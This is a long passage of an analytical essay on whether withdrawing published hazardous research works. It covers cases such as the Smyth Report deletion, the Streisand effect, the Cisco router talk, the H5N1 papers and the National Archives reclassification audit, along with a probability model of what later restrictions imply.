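### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

In August 1945, a few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released an official account of how the United States had built the bomb. It became known as the Smyth Report, after the physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote it. Even the officials responsible for secrecy had wanted a report, because they thought a fairly full official account would limit what anyone else could reveal.

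According to a sentence in the first edition, of about 1,000 copies, an unforeseen poisoning effect had very nearly prevented the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington, from operating. Poisoning occurs when some products of a reactor's chain reaction absorb the neutrons that keep it going, which weakens the reaction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had considered the Hanford problem a borderline secret while Smyth was writing.

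Princeton University Press published its own edition in September, and all 60,000 copies sold on the first day, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. By then someone on the bomb project had removed the sentence. In a transcription under Princeton's title, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the paragraph still explains what poisoning is and that nobody could predict how serious it would be, but ends there. Most other differences between the editions were cosmetic, such as full names in place of initials, so the deletion would have stood out to anyone who compared them.

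A Russian translation appeared in 1946. It followed the Princeton edition but included, word for word, the sentence missing from that edition. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one technically trained Soviet reader had studied the report closely and that the information about Hanford was no longer secret.

Kramish had good evidence that someone had compared the editions, but not that the deletion helped the Soviet bomb project. A careful reader of the first edition would have seen the sentence anyway, and nothing indicates that Soviet engineers took it more seriously because Princeton had left it out. They also had better sources, as the physicist von Hippel notes: two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

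In his 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how much other countries' weapons owed to American publications or to spying. He suspected that neither mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and knowing that a bomb would work. He also listed the effect that nearly stopped Hanford among the major secrets the report had not disclosed, which is only partly correct. The first edition didn't name xenon, the element responsible, but it did reveal that some fission product had almost shut down the plant.

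A reader who owned several copies later reported that the 1945 British edition and a 1947 printing by the US Government Printing Office both kept the sentence. Library catalogues confirm that the office reprinted its 1945 edition, *A general account of the development of methods of using atomic energy*, in 1947 and was still printing Smyth's *General account* in 1954. Catalogues don't reproduce the wording, so the claim about the sentence rests on that one reader's comparison.

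If the reader is right, the Russian translators could have taken the sentence from the British edition, and the US government kept printing a sentence it had removed from the bestselling version. This looks more like poor coordination than a determined attempt to suppress it. The case is therefore good evidence that people notice deletions, but weak evidence that deletions cause harm.

### Why suppression attracts attention

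The Streisand effect takes its name from a much clearer case. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online collection of pictures of the California coast included her house. Jansen and Martin (2015) report in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that the picture had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by Streisand's lawyers. Within a month of the publicity it had more than 420,000.

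An attempt to suppress information can attract attention for three reasons. People enjoy reading about a conflict even if they don't care what it is about. They also infer from the effort to hide the information that it must be valuable. And many people resent being told what they may not read, so they look for it or share it out of spite.

The most worrying of these for dangerous research is the inference that a withdrawn paper is valuable. Someone who reads about a lawsuit for entertainment will rarely go on to build a weapon, but a person already looking for one may take a withdrawal as a sign that the paper is useful. A retraction usually suggests that the work is unreliable, which may be one reason Davis found so few public copies of retracted articles. His result is weaker evidence about papers that an owner withdraws because the methods in them would work.

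Jansen and Martin argue that attempts at censorship don't backfire automatically. Powerful people who do something others might consider unjust have five ways to limit the outrage, and their opponents have a response to each. Streisand used hardly any of the five ways effectively.

| How a censor limits outrage | How opponents respond | What Streisand did |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the censorship | Expose it | Filed a lawsuit that the public soon heard about |
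| Discredits the target | Show the target's worth | Did not try; the photographer could point out that he was documenting coastal erosion |
| Presents the act in a better light | Describe it as unjust | Called it a matter of privacy, but ran no campaign to persuade people |
| Uses official channels to make the act look fair | Distrust those channels and seek public support | Went to court to win the case, which did nothing to calm the public |
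| Intimidates or rewards people | Resist | Demanded $50 million, which made people angrier |

Jansen and Martin wrote mainly to help people resist censorship, so their framework fits withdrawals imposed on authors better than those authors choose themselves. If a government or company suppresses someone else's paper, the author has a reason to fight and may know journalists. If authors withdraw their own paper because it worries them, nobody has silenced them, and there is much less cause for outrage. A voluntary withdrawal should therefore backfire less often, although readers may still infer that the paper is valuable.

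Hiding censorship is the most effective tactic while it stays hidden, but it makes the consequences worse if people find out. In 2009 the commodities company Trafigura obtained a British court order that stopped *The Guardian* from reporting a question in Parliament about toxic waste, and even from mentioning the order. The newspaper reported only that it had been barred from reporting something. Twitter users worked out the rest overnight, and the three-year-old waste story grew into a much bigger story about press freedom.

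### What happened when China blocked Instagram

Most evidence on the Streisand effect is anecdotal. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) uses data from before and after the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. Anyone who wanted to keep using Instagram there needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer elsewhere.

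Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China during September and October, from randomly chosen areas that held about a quarter of the population. Since the block on Instagram stopped ordinary access, they could assume that anyone posting from the mainland afterwards was evading it. They also tracked downloads of VPN apps, new Twitter accounts, and visits to Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had already blocked.

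After the block, the average number of people in the sample who posted on Instagram on a given day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The block therefore did not produce a Streisand effect, which would have increased Instagram use. But the daily average was still 53 percent of its earlier level, which is high given how few people in China had used VPNs before. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China.

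People who had installed a VPN to see their friends' photographs could now read everything else the government had blocked. New Twitter accounts from the mainland rose more than 600 percent on the day of the block. Twitter activity did not jump in Hong Kong, where the block didn't apply, which suggests that the protests alone were not the cause. Blocked Wikipedia pages gained roughly 160,000 views, and on the second day people were reading about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". They distinguish it from the Streisand effect because it requires only that people want to keep a habit, not that they feel anger or curiosity about the blocked material.

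The study is limited because people who tag their location may differ from those who don't, and the Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide. It also examined a service that millions of people opened every day. Few people consult a single virology paper daily, so withdrawing one would probably create little demand for ways around the restriction. But a programmer who has built a product on a withdrawn AI model has a strong reason to find another copy, and learns which sites keep withdrawn models while looking for it.

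Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when censorship is sudden, people have no easy substitute for what was blocked, and they are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. They note that China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, possibly to wean people off it. The owner of a hazardous work can't copy that approach, because more people would save the work during a gradual withdrawal.

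Their data also support the argument from friction. They estimated that before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland, although VPNs were not very hard to get. In an interview with Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, Roberts said that most internet users are impatient, so small differences in how easy something is to reach can change what they read. When censorship is visible, by contrast, they learn that the government has something to hide. An owner who wants to make a work harder to find would do best not to announce the change.

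### The removals nobody hears about

It is easy to show that suppression sometimes attracts attention, but much harder to show that it does so on average, because successful censorship leaves little trace and the famous cases tend to be failures. Jansen and Martin acknowledge that studying only famous failures provides no control group, and they think powerful censors usually succeed.

Suppose 1,000 owners each withdraw a work, and ten of the withdrawals backfire. If journalists cover all ten of those but only five of the other 990, someone who follows the news will think that withdrawal backfires two times in three, when the true rate is one in a hundred.

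Nobody knows how often withdrawing dangerous research draws attention to it, and figures from other fields are scarce. In 2016 Minhui Xue and colleagues studied web pages that Google had removed from some of its search results, and whose addresses someone then republished. On average, republishing the addresses produced no surge in traffic, although some pages did get one. Google also receives a great many requests to remove links, and hardly any become a public controversy. So the survivorship objection is probably right about the general public, and an owner shouldn't assume that a withdrawal will make the news.

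A low rate doesn't settle the matter, because a rare backfire can be very harmful. Let *b* be the probability that a withdrawal backfires, and *a* the extra harm if it does, as a share of the harm to expect with no restriction. Adding this to the earlier formula gives

expected recall = (*q* × *f*) − *d* − (*b* × *a*).

Suppose that the friction from withdrawal averts 20 percent of the harm and that defenders lose nothing. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of a backfire is below 20 percent, provided a backfire would add as much harm as the work would have done anyway (*a* = 100 percent). If a backfire would add five times that harm, the chance must be below 4 percent.

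The value of *a* depends on who notices. A diving company in the Maldives once sued the owners of a scuba forum because users had called its equipment unsafe. The national press ignored the case, but divers heard about it and learned that the company had recently changed its name. Because the company sold to divers, this publicity was enough to do damage.

Withdrawn research can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If only a few hundred people have the skills to misuse a laboratory method, many of them probably read the same journals and forums, and a discussion there could reach most of them without any newspaper coverage. Jansen and Martin describe censored information as layered like an onion, with a few people at the centre who know a great deal and many further out who know little or nothing. Keeping the outer layers ignorant protects a government from embarrassment, but it does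 much less to prevent misuse if the people who might misuse the research are near the centre.

This is a good reply to the survivorship objection, but it is limited because specialists often already know about a work, and then they learn from a withdrawal only that its owner is worried. Withdrawal does the most damage when the work is in their field but they had overlooked it. Virologists had overlooked the Wuhan sequences for about a year, and paid them far more attention after Bloom reported the deletion.

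### Michael Lynn's talk on Cisco routers

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to speak at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. He had found a way to run his own program on a router made by Cisco, whose machines carried much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had believed an attacker could do little more than crash a Cisco router. Cisco had already released a fix for the flaw Lynn used, but someone could apply his general approach to other flaws.

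In 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show at the Black Hat security conference how Cisco routers could be attacked. ISS at first supported the talk but later agreed with Cisco to withdraw it. Shortly before the conference, workers tore Lynn's slides out of the printed proceedings. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The two companies went to court the same day, and the next day he accepted a settlement that barred him from presenting the material again. Copies of the slides soon appeared online. When ISS's lawyers demanded that websites remove them, other sites posted them.

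All three causes of the Streisand effect were present. A researcher who quits his job to give a talk makes a good story, two companies had shown that they took his results seriously, and many security researchers strongly believe in disclosing flaws. The tactics that Jansen and Martin describe also failed. Cisco could hardly hide the censorship from people whose books had missing pages, and the lawsuit made Lynn look like the underdog.

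The case supports the point about small communities even more strongly. Conference attendees were among the people best able to repeat Lynn's work, and some hackers reportedly tried to do so that week. If the companies had not intervened, the talk would still have attracted interest because the result was new, but probably less.

The extra attention may not have done much harm. Nobody has reported that the talk led to an attack on routers across the internet, and the publicity gave Cisco's customers a reason to install a fix that many had probably ignored. When a patch exists, the attention drawn by a withdrawal alerts defenders as well as attackers. The outcome would have been much worse if Cisco had had no fix.

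### The deleted post on LessWrong

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on the online forum LessWrong. He suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help create it. If so, reading the argument might put someone at risk. The idea later became known as "Roko's basilisk", after a mythical creature that kills people who look at it.

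Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, rebuked Roko angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for about five years. Some readers had found the idea distressing. Yudkowsky later said that he hadn't thought the argument was correct, but had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would immediately publish it.

The deletion backfired. People discussed the idea on other sites, often as an example of secrecy at LessWrong, and by 2014 the online magazine *Slate* had covered it. Many people who have never visited the forum now know about the basilisk. Roko's post was long and technical, and without the ban it would probably have been forgotten, as most forum posts are.

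Here too, the reaction made the idea seem more important, because the forum's most respected member had treated it as dangerous. The ban also offended people who had joined a site devoted to open argument. The harmful part was an idea, so deleting the post removed very little of it. Each time a moderator deleted a new mention of the idea, users had another reason to ask about it.

But audience size is a poor measure of the harm. The argument rests on unusual assumptions about how future machines and present people might influence each other's decisions, and the readers most likely to be upset were those who already took such assumptions seriously. Many of them were on LessWrong in 2010. Most of the much larger audience that later heard about the basilisk found it silly. If the ban did harm, it was probably mainly by convincing a small group of readers that there was something to fear.

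Both cases are well known because the withdrawals backfired, so they do not show how often that happens. Moderators and conference organisers presumably remove other material that no one remembers.

### When backfire is likely

The risk of drawing attention is greatest when someone wants the work to stay public and knows how to get publicity, as Lynn and the Weizmann scientists' supporters did. An owner can often learn in advance whether anyone will object. A private request to the people who hold copies is less likely to provoke them than a lawyer's letter. If they refuse, the owner has to decide whether a public fight would do more harm than leaving the copies available.

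It also matters whether people can still get the work when they hear about the withdrawal. Attention does little damage if nobody can find a copy, but in the Lynn and WizardLM-2 cases, people could download one while the story was still news. An owner who expects publicity should therefore try to deal with the obvious copies before announcing the withdrawal. US officials similarly consider whether they can recover information without drawing undue attention to it.

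The form of the withdrawal affects how much it reveals. Removing one sentence from a long report, as the Princeton edition did, points readers to that sentence, whereas removing a whole chapter makes the sensitive part harder to identify. The notice shouldn't name the dangerous method. Nor should it give a false reason, such as an error in the data, because that would draw more attention if someone found out. The safest wording is probably a short, true statement that the authors have withdrawn the work, with a contact address for people who need it.

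Finally, the owner has to consider who already knows about the work. The risk of drawing attention is greatest for a work that skilled people have overlooked but could use as soon as someone pointed it out. People will certainly notice the withdrawal of a famous paper, but most of them will already have heard of it. Quietly withdrawing an obscure paper may go unnoticed for years, but it also averts less harm because few people would have found the paper anyway.

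## Whether a later restriction shows that release was a mistake

People who notice a withdrawal may judge the authors as well as the work. Some take the withdrawal as evidence that the release was a mistake, but owners also restrict works for other reasons.

### Three reasons to restrict a published work

One reason to restrict a work is that its authors should have held it back, given what they knew or could have found out with reasonable effort. Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team, for example, should not have released its model before running the required test, whether or not the model was dangerous.

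A release can also be sensible at the time and become dangerous because the world changes, as when cheap synthetic DNA made published virus sequences easier to misuse. Similarly, a new AI model may be able to extract a dangerous method from repository data that had been harmless for years. Restricting such a work suggests that its release was a mistake only if the authors could have foreseen the change. For example, anyone who publishes a sequence today can foresee that synthesis will get cheaper.

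A later restriction may itself be wrong. The short-lived secrecy order on the Weizmann Institute's identification scheme showed a good deal about how the US Army reviewed patents, but it gave no reason to think the inventors should have kept the scheme secret.

Of these reasons, only a misjudged release supports the evidence norm. How much can be inferred about a release from a later restriction therefore depends on how often each reason leads to a restriction.

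### Working out the probability

Suppose that authors publish 10,000 items and should have withheld 2 percent of them, judging by what they could have known at the time. Call those 200 items bad releases and the other 9,800 sound ones. Owners later restrict 30 percent of the bad releases, which is 60 items, and 1 percent of the sound ones, which is 98. The chance that a restricted item was a bad release is then

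60 / (60 + 98) ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percent.

The norm is correct here as a claim about probability. The restriction raises the chance that the release was a mistake from 2 percent to 38 percent, which is a good reason to look into the release. But someone who took every restriction as proof of a mistake would be wrong 62 percent of the time.

The answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound releases that owners later restrict.

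| False-alarm rate | Sound releases restricted | Bad releases restricted | Chance that a restricted item was a bad release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | 60 | 86% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 60 | 55% |
| 1% | 98 | 60 | 38% |
| 2% | 196 | 60 | 23% |
| 5% | 490 | 60 | 11% |

Sound releases outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many restrictions on sound releases. A restricted item is more likely than not to have been a bad release only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.6 percent. The norm is much more reliable when publishers are careless. If authors should have withheld 10 percent of what they published, and the other rates stay the same, the chance that a restricted item was a bad release rises from 38 to 77 percent.

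"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name because it includes works that became dangerous after a sensible release. If 60 of the 98 sound releases were of this kind and owners restricted the other 38 for no good reason, then 120 of the 158 restrictions, or 76 percent, were justified when owners made them, but only half of those 120 followed from a bad release. An observer who found that most of the restrictions were right could wrongly conclude that most of the releases had been mistakes.

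In this example, owners never restrict 140 of the 200 bad releases. The absence of a restriction is weak evidence that a release was sound, since it lowers the chance of a mistake only from 2 percent to 1.4 percent. An organisation that studied only the releases it restricted would miss 70 percent of its mistakes.

### The audit of the National Archives

No one seems to have measured these rates for scientific papers. The best figures on late restriction concern US government records. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid wrote to the National Archives about documents that had disappeared from its open shelves. The Archivist, Allen Weinstein, had the Information Security Oversight Office examine every effort since 1995 to find and remove records that agencies believed still contained secrets. The auditors found ten such efforts, which had removed at least 25,315 records from public access.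 According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that campaigns for declassification, the public had previously been told of only about 9,500.

The auditors examined 1,353 of the withdrawn records. They rated a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record clearly met the standard for continued classification, and inappropriate if none did or if the agency had reclassified the record without following the proper procedure. They rated a withdrawal questionable if the record needed more research or the agency's guide was too vague. Overall, they rated 64 percent of the withdrawals appropriate, 24 percent inappropriate and 12 percent questionable, but the results varied widely between programmes.

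| Programme | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

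The overall percentages pool samples that were not proportional to the size of the programmes. The Air Force accounted for 70 percent of all withdrawals but only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting the five programmes by size gives about 71 percent appropriate, 17 percent questionable and 12 percent inappropriate, so the share of clear errors was probably closer to an eighth than a quarter. These figures are still approximate, because the auditors did not sample the remaining programmes and, when the Air Force boxes they wanted were missing, took the next relevant box on the shelf.

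The National Archives (2006) announced the audit's results and quoted Weinstein as saying that more than one in three of the documents "should not have been tampered with". His figure counts every questionable record as a wrongful withdrawal, which the auditors did not do. J. William Leonard, who directed the audit, was more careful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* quotes him as disappointed that trained classifiers who had the latest guides were clearly right only 64 percent of the time.

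### How the agencies went wrong

Many of the original releases had been mistakes. Agencies had declassified much of the material in the mid-1990s, before they had proper training and procedures, and their reviewers often failed to recognise another agency's secrets. In the State Department files, reviewers had marked documents with a "D", which meant "deny" at some points and "declassified" at others, or an "R", which could mean "release" or "refer". Some records that the agencies had wanted to keep secret went onto the open shelves, and some that they had wanted to release did not.

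Agencies made new mistakes when they tried to correct the old ones. They often assumed, without checking, that a record had been released without proper authority. The CIA withdrew 28 of the documents a researcher had put online, even though it had apparently released them under the Freedom of Information Act. It also withdrew some records from the State Department files because they contained the word "intelligence", though they did not mention the CIA. Agencies made more errors when the supposed secret belonged to someone else. They also seldom considered whether a record should stay classified after deciding that the rules allowed it.

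The CIA withdrew unclassified State Department records so that nobody could tell from the gaps in the files what it was protecting. It first picked out a set of records from the 55 boxes. Its own reviewers proposed keeping less than 1 percent of these entirely secret and 68 percent partly secret, and releasing the other 32 percent in full. The agency withheld them all, along with a roughly equal number of unclassified records. It had considered closing all 55 boxes instead.

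Withdrawing unclassified records as decoys makes the sensitive ones harder to find, but it also means that a record's withdrawal is not, by itself, evidence that releasing it was a mistake. The practice also delayed historians' access to the unclassified records. Some historians requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and most of those requests had been pending for up to four years.

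A restriction can be improper even if circumstances have changed since the release, as FEMA's withdrawals show. In 1994 the agency had cleared 134 records at the Eisenhower Library for release. After the attacks of September 2001, archivists searched for open records that might help terrorists and brought these to FEMA's attention. FEMA classified two of them completely and the rest in part. The auditors rated all 134 withdrawals inappropriate, because in 2002 no agency was allowed to reclassify information that it had properly released. They did not decide whether the records were dangerous, so FEMA may have been right to release them in 1994 and right to worry about them in 2002.

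Some of the Air Force's apparent errors may also have been correct when it made them. The auditors used the newest version of its guide, which allowed more information to be released than earlier versions had. Standards can loosen as well as tighten, so a restriction that looks unjustified now may have followed the standard at the time.

A rating of "appropriate" did not necessarily mean that a record was dangerous, either. About 45 percent of the appropriate withdrawals from the online documents were made solely because the record named a CIA official. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, and the CIA had already released one of those names elsewhere. Staff at the Kennedy Library feared they had wrongly declassified 405 records and asked other agencies to check them. The agencies decided that 319 were unclassified or could be released in full, although the auditors rated 98 percent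 of their sample from the library as appropriate. Both judgements can be right if the agencies chose to release information that they could lawfully have kept secret.

In April 2006 the agencies agreed to interim rules requiring the National Archives to tell the public each time it withdrew records for classification, and how many. The notice left in place of each record would identify it and explain its removal as precisely as possible. Secret agreements with the CIA and the Air Force had governed some of the withdrawals, and Weinstein ordered the Archives never to sign another. The agencies also agreed in principle to a shared declassification programme, and the Archives promised to return wrongly withdrawn records to the shelves.

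### What the audit implies for research papers

The audit seems to support the norm more than the invented example does, since well over 38 percent of the withdrawals were appropriate. Most of the records were more than 25 years old. Secrets usually become less sensitive with age, so a record that still met the standard in 2006 had probably met it in the 1990s, and its release was probably a mistake.

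But the figures bear only indirectly on scientific papers. The agencies were searching for improper releases, so they were bound to find more than an author who comes across a danger by chance. They also applied a legal standard that a single name could satisfy, whereas an author has to ask whether someone could use the paper to do serious harm. Most importantly, the agencies could withdraw records quietly and with few consequences for themselves. Authors who withdraw a paper lose citations and must explain themselves to colleagues, so they probably restrict fewer papers that were properly released, which would lower the false-alarm rate and strengthen the norm. New discoveries would weaken it, because a paper in a fast-moving field is much more likely than a memo from the 1950s to become dangerous after a sensible release.

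The audit can't provide the other rates in the calculation because the auditors looked only at records that someone had removed. They could not estimate how many improper releases were still on the shelves or what share of all releases had been improper.

### What the norm does to authors

Suppose an author notices a danger in a paper she published two years ago. Withdrawing it might avert some harm, but it will hurt her if her colleagues and funders treat withdrawal as an admission that she was wrong to publish. Leaving the paper up won't hurt her unless someone misuses it and others trace the misuse back to her. The norm therefore discourages the person who probably understands the danger best from acting on it. This is most unfair when publishing wasn't a mistake and the danger comes from changes in the world since then.

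How serious this is depends on recall. In the invented example, owners made 120 justified restrictions. Suppose the norm deters them from making half of these, and each dangerous item would do one unit of harm if left alone. If recall is 20 percent, the lost restrictions would have averted 60 × 0.2 = 12 units. The norm offsets that loss if it also makes authors careful enough to prevent about 12 of the 200 bad releases. If recall is 68 percent, it would have to prevent about 45.

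People who believe that late restriction achieves very little have a consistent reason to favour the norm, which discourages it, while those who think that making papers harder to get works well have more reason to worry. This reasoning leaves out the sound papers that nervous authors would never publish, which count against the norm, and the unjustified restrictions it might prevent, which count in its favour. Nobody knows how many authors the norm would deter.

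### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Even a reviewer who wants to be fair may find it hard to judge a release by what the authors knew at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8 percent of patients died from it. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the odds, which were the same in both versions, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of the decision.

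This error is called outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes people who know what happened overestimate how predictable it was. A reviewer looking back at a dangerous paper may have both biases, thinking that the danger was obvious and that the authors decided badly.

In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students tended to trust a classmate less after a better choice that lost than after a worse choice that won. They imagined the classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with each of them winning $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the deck has few red ones, but much less sense after a red card. When the classmate lost both times, 12 of 29 students became less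 willing to let the classmate choose again, and three became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 became more willing and only one became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online, but this time nobody saw the same decision with both outcomes. The gap in ratings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original, where many students had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Telling reviewers to ignore what happened later is evidently not enough to remove the effect.

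However, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey pointed out that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision. People can also learn how likely a bad result is by looking at a series of similar decisions. Researchers have disagreed about when inferences from outcomes are fair and when they are biased. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, argued that researchers could study how people judge by outcomes without settling that question.

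Someone who knows only that authors have withdrawn a paper is right to think it more likely that they should not have published it. But if the authors' organisation kept a record of the decision to publish, its reviewers can read what the authors knew, what they checked and which risks they discussed. The withdrawal then adds little to that evidence. An organisation without such a record can only guess, as an outsider would.

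### Rule 407

American courts face a similar problem when a defendant makes a repair after an accident. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars an injured person from proving negligence or a product defect by pointing to a precaution the defendant took after the injury. Boyko and Vacca (2007), in *Who Knew?*, trace the idea to an English case of 1869. In 1883 the Minnesota Supreme Court applied it to a railway that had repaired a switch. The court reasoned that the more careful people are, the more likely they are to add a safeguard after an unexpected accident, and that treating the safeguard as an admission "virtually holds out an inducement for continued negligence".

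The committee that drafted the federal rule gave two grounds for it. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because a careful person might make one too. The committee conceded that this ground alone did not justify excluding the evidence, since a jury could still reasonably infer fault from a repair. It gave more weight to the second ground, that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. Both points apply to the evidence norm. A restriction is some evidence that release was a mistake, but an organisation may still do better not to hold the restriction against the authors.

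The rule is only an analogy here, because it governs what a jury may hear about legal liability, and an organisation's review of its own work isn't a trial. Lawyers can still bring up a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Since 1997 the federal rule has applied only to steps taken after the injury, so it would not protect an author who withdraws a paper before anyone has misused it. Boyko and Vacca think, though, that a jury would probably see an early precaution as a sign of care.

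Courts have disagreed about whether to admit evidence that a defendant took a precaution after an injury but before knowing of it. In Oregon, a landowner put up clearer warnings at a hot spring four months after the water scalded a two-year-old and two months before learning of the accident. The Oregon Supreme Court let the jury hear about the new signs because they were not a response to the injury. In Iowa, a patient who caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1985 wanted to show that his surgeon began warning patients of that risk the next year. The Iowa Supreme Court excluded this evidence, reasoning that the rule should also protect people who act merely because they discover that a change is needed. An author who learns of a new danger in an old paper is in much the same position as the surgeon.

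### Learning without blame

Defenders of the norm can reply that they want organisations to learn from restrictions, which doesn't require punishing anyone. On this version, a restriction starts an inquiry whose result isn't decided in advance. If the organisation finds that it misjudged the release, it changes what it checks before publication. If circumstances have changed since publication, it can schedule regular reviews of old work, and if the restriction was wrong, it can restore access. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reviewing a decision from the point of view of the person who made it.

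An organisation could guard against outcome bias by giving the original release file to someone who doesn't know about the restriction and asking whether they would have published the work. It should also give them the files of a few works that nobody has restricted. Otherwise the reader will guess why they were given the file, and the organisation won't find bad releases that it hasn't already noticed.

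This reply works well inside an organisation that keeps good records, but outsiders see the withdrawal and not the inquiry, so they will go on guessing that release was a mistake. An author who worries about her reputation will take that into account. Authors also have to trust the people who run the inquiry not to use it against them. That was probably hard at Conjecture, where the coordinator who decided whether to restrict a project was also the chief executive.

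## Whether access can be narrowed to those who need it

Conjecture had only one level between public and secret, a loosely defined "private" level that it told staff to use sparingly. Managed access is a stricter middle level because a custodian vets each reader.

If managed access works, it largely answers the objection that restricting published research also takes it away from defenders. In the earlier example, the loss to defenders brought the net benefit of recall down to minus 5 percent. A custodian who cut that loss from 25 percent to 5 percent would raise the net benefit to plus 15 percent, making the restriction worthwhile.

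### The bird flu papers

The US government tried to arrange managed access for two papers on H5N1 bird flu in the winter of 2011–12. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections. A US health agency had paid two groups to study whether the virus could become more contagious, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each group made a version that spread between ferrets in separate cages. Most scientists accept ferrets as a stand-in for people, though a virus may behave differently in humans.

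Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both groups, did not realise until then that the results were dual-use, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for Congress. By the time officials considered a restriction, an audience of flu researchers had already heard that the experiment worked, so a restriction could at most protect the detailed methods.

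The US biosecurity advisory board reviewed both manuscripts in October. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. More than 20 members defended this advice in a comment that both journals printed. According to Grant's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*, they feared that the complete papers could help terrorists obtain a dangerous strain.

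The board also urged the government to set up a secure way of sharing the missing details with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. The health department accepted the advice and began working on such a system. The department had no power to stop the journals from publishing, but both journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 many leading flu researchers, including both research groups, agreed to pause this kind of experiment while governments discussed what to do.

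### Why no sharing system was ready

Officials had to settle who would store the methods, who could see them, and what would happen to a reader who passed them on. They also had to decide how to handle later research. A virologist who received the methods might want to publish a study that built on them, and that study could reveal the restricted methods. The system would then have to restrict the new study too, and perhaps later studies that built on it.

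Sharing across borders was even harder. Countries give flu samples to an international network under an agreement that links access to the viruses with a share in the benefits of research on them. A country whose scientists were denied the results might stop supplying samples. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a small group of flu and public health experts, who concluded that international agreements and national laws would complicate any system for restricting access. They recommended publishing both papers in full.

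US export law also complicates restricted access, because giving controlled technical information to a foreign student can count as an export, even on a US campus. Basic research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt, but Gottron and Shea explain that it can lose the exemption if a funding agreement lets the government review it for security reasons before publication. A university could therefore need a licence to share restricted research with its own foreign students, though not to share ordinary published work.

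Gottron and Shea thought the government might overcome these obstacles if it invested enough. It already vetted scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous pathogens and ran other databases with restricted access. The H5N1 episode is good evidence that nobody can improvise an international sharing system in a few months while two journals wait to publish, but much weaker evidence that nobody could build one in advance.

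### The board changes its mind

After the WHO meeting, NIH asked both groups to submit revised manuscripts. The board met again at the end of March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's revised version.

The board attributed the change to new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease and a classified security briefing. The viruses also seemed less dangerous than many people had feared. Kawaoka's did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder disease. The majority concluded that the data posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and might help health officials watch for a pandemic.

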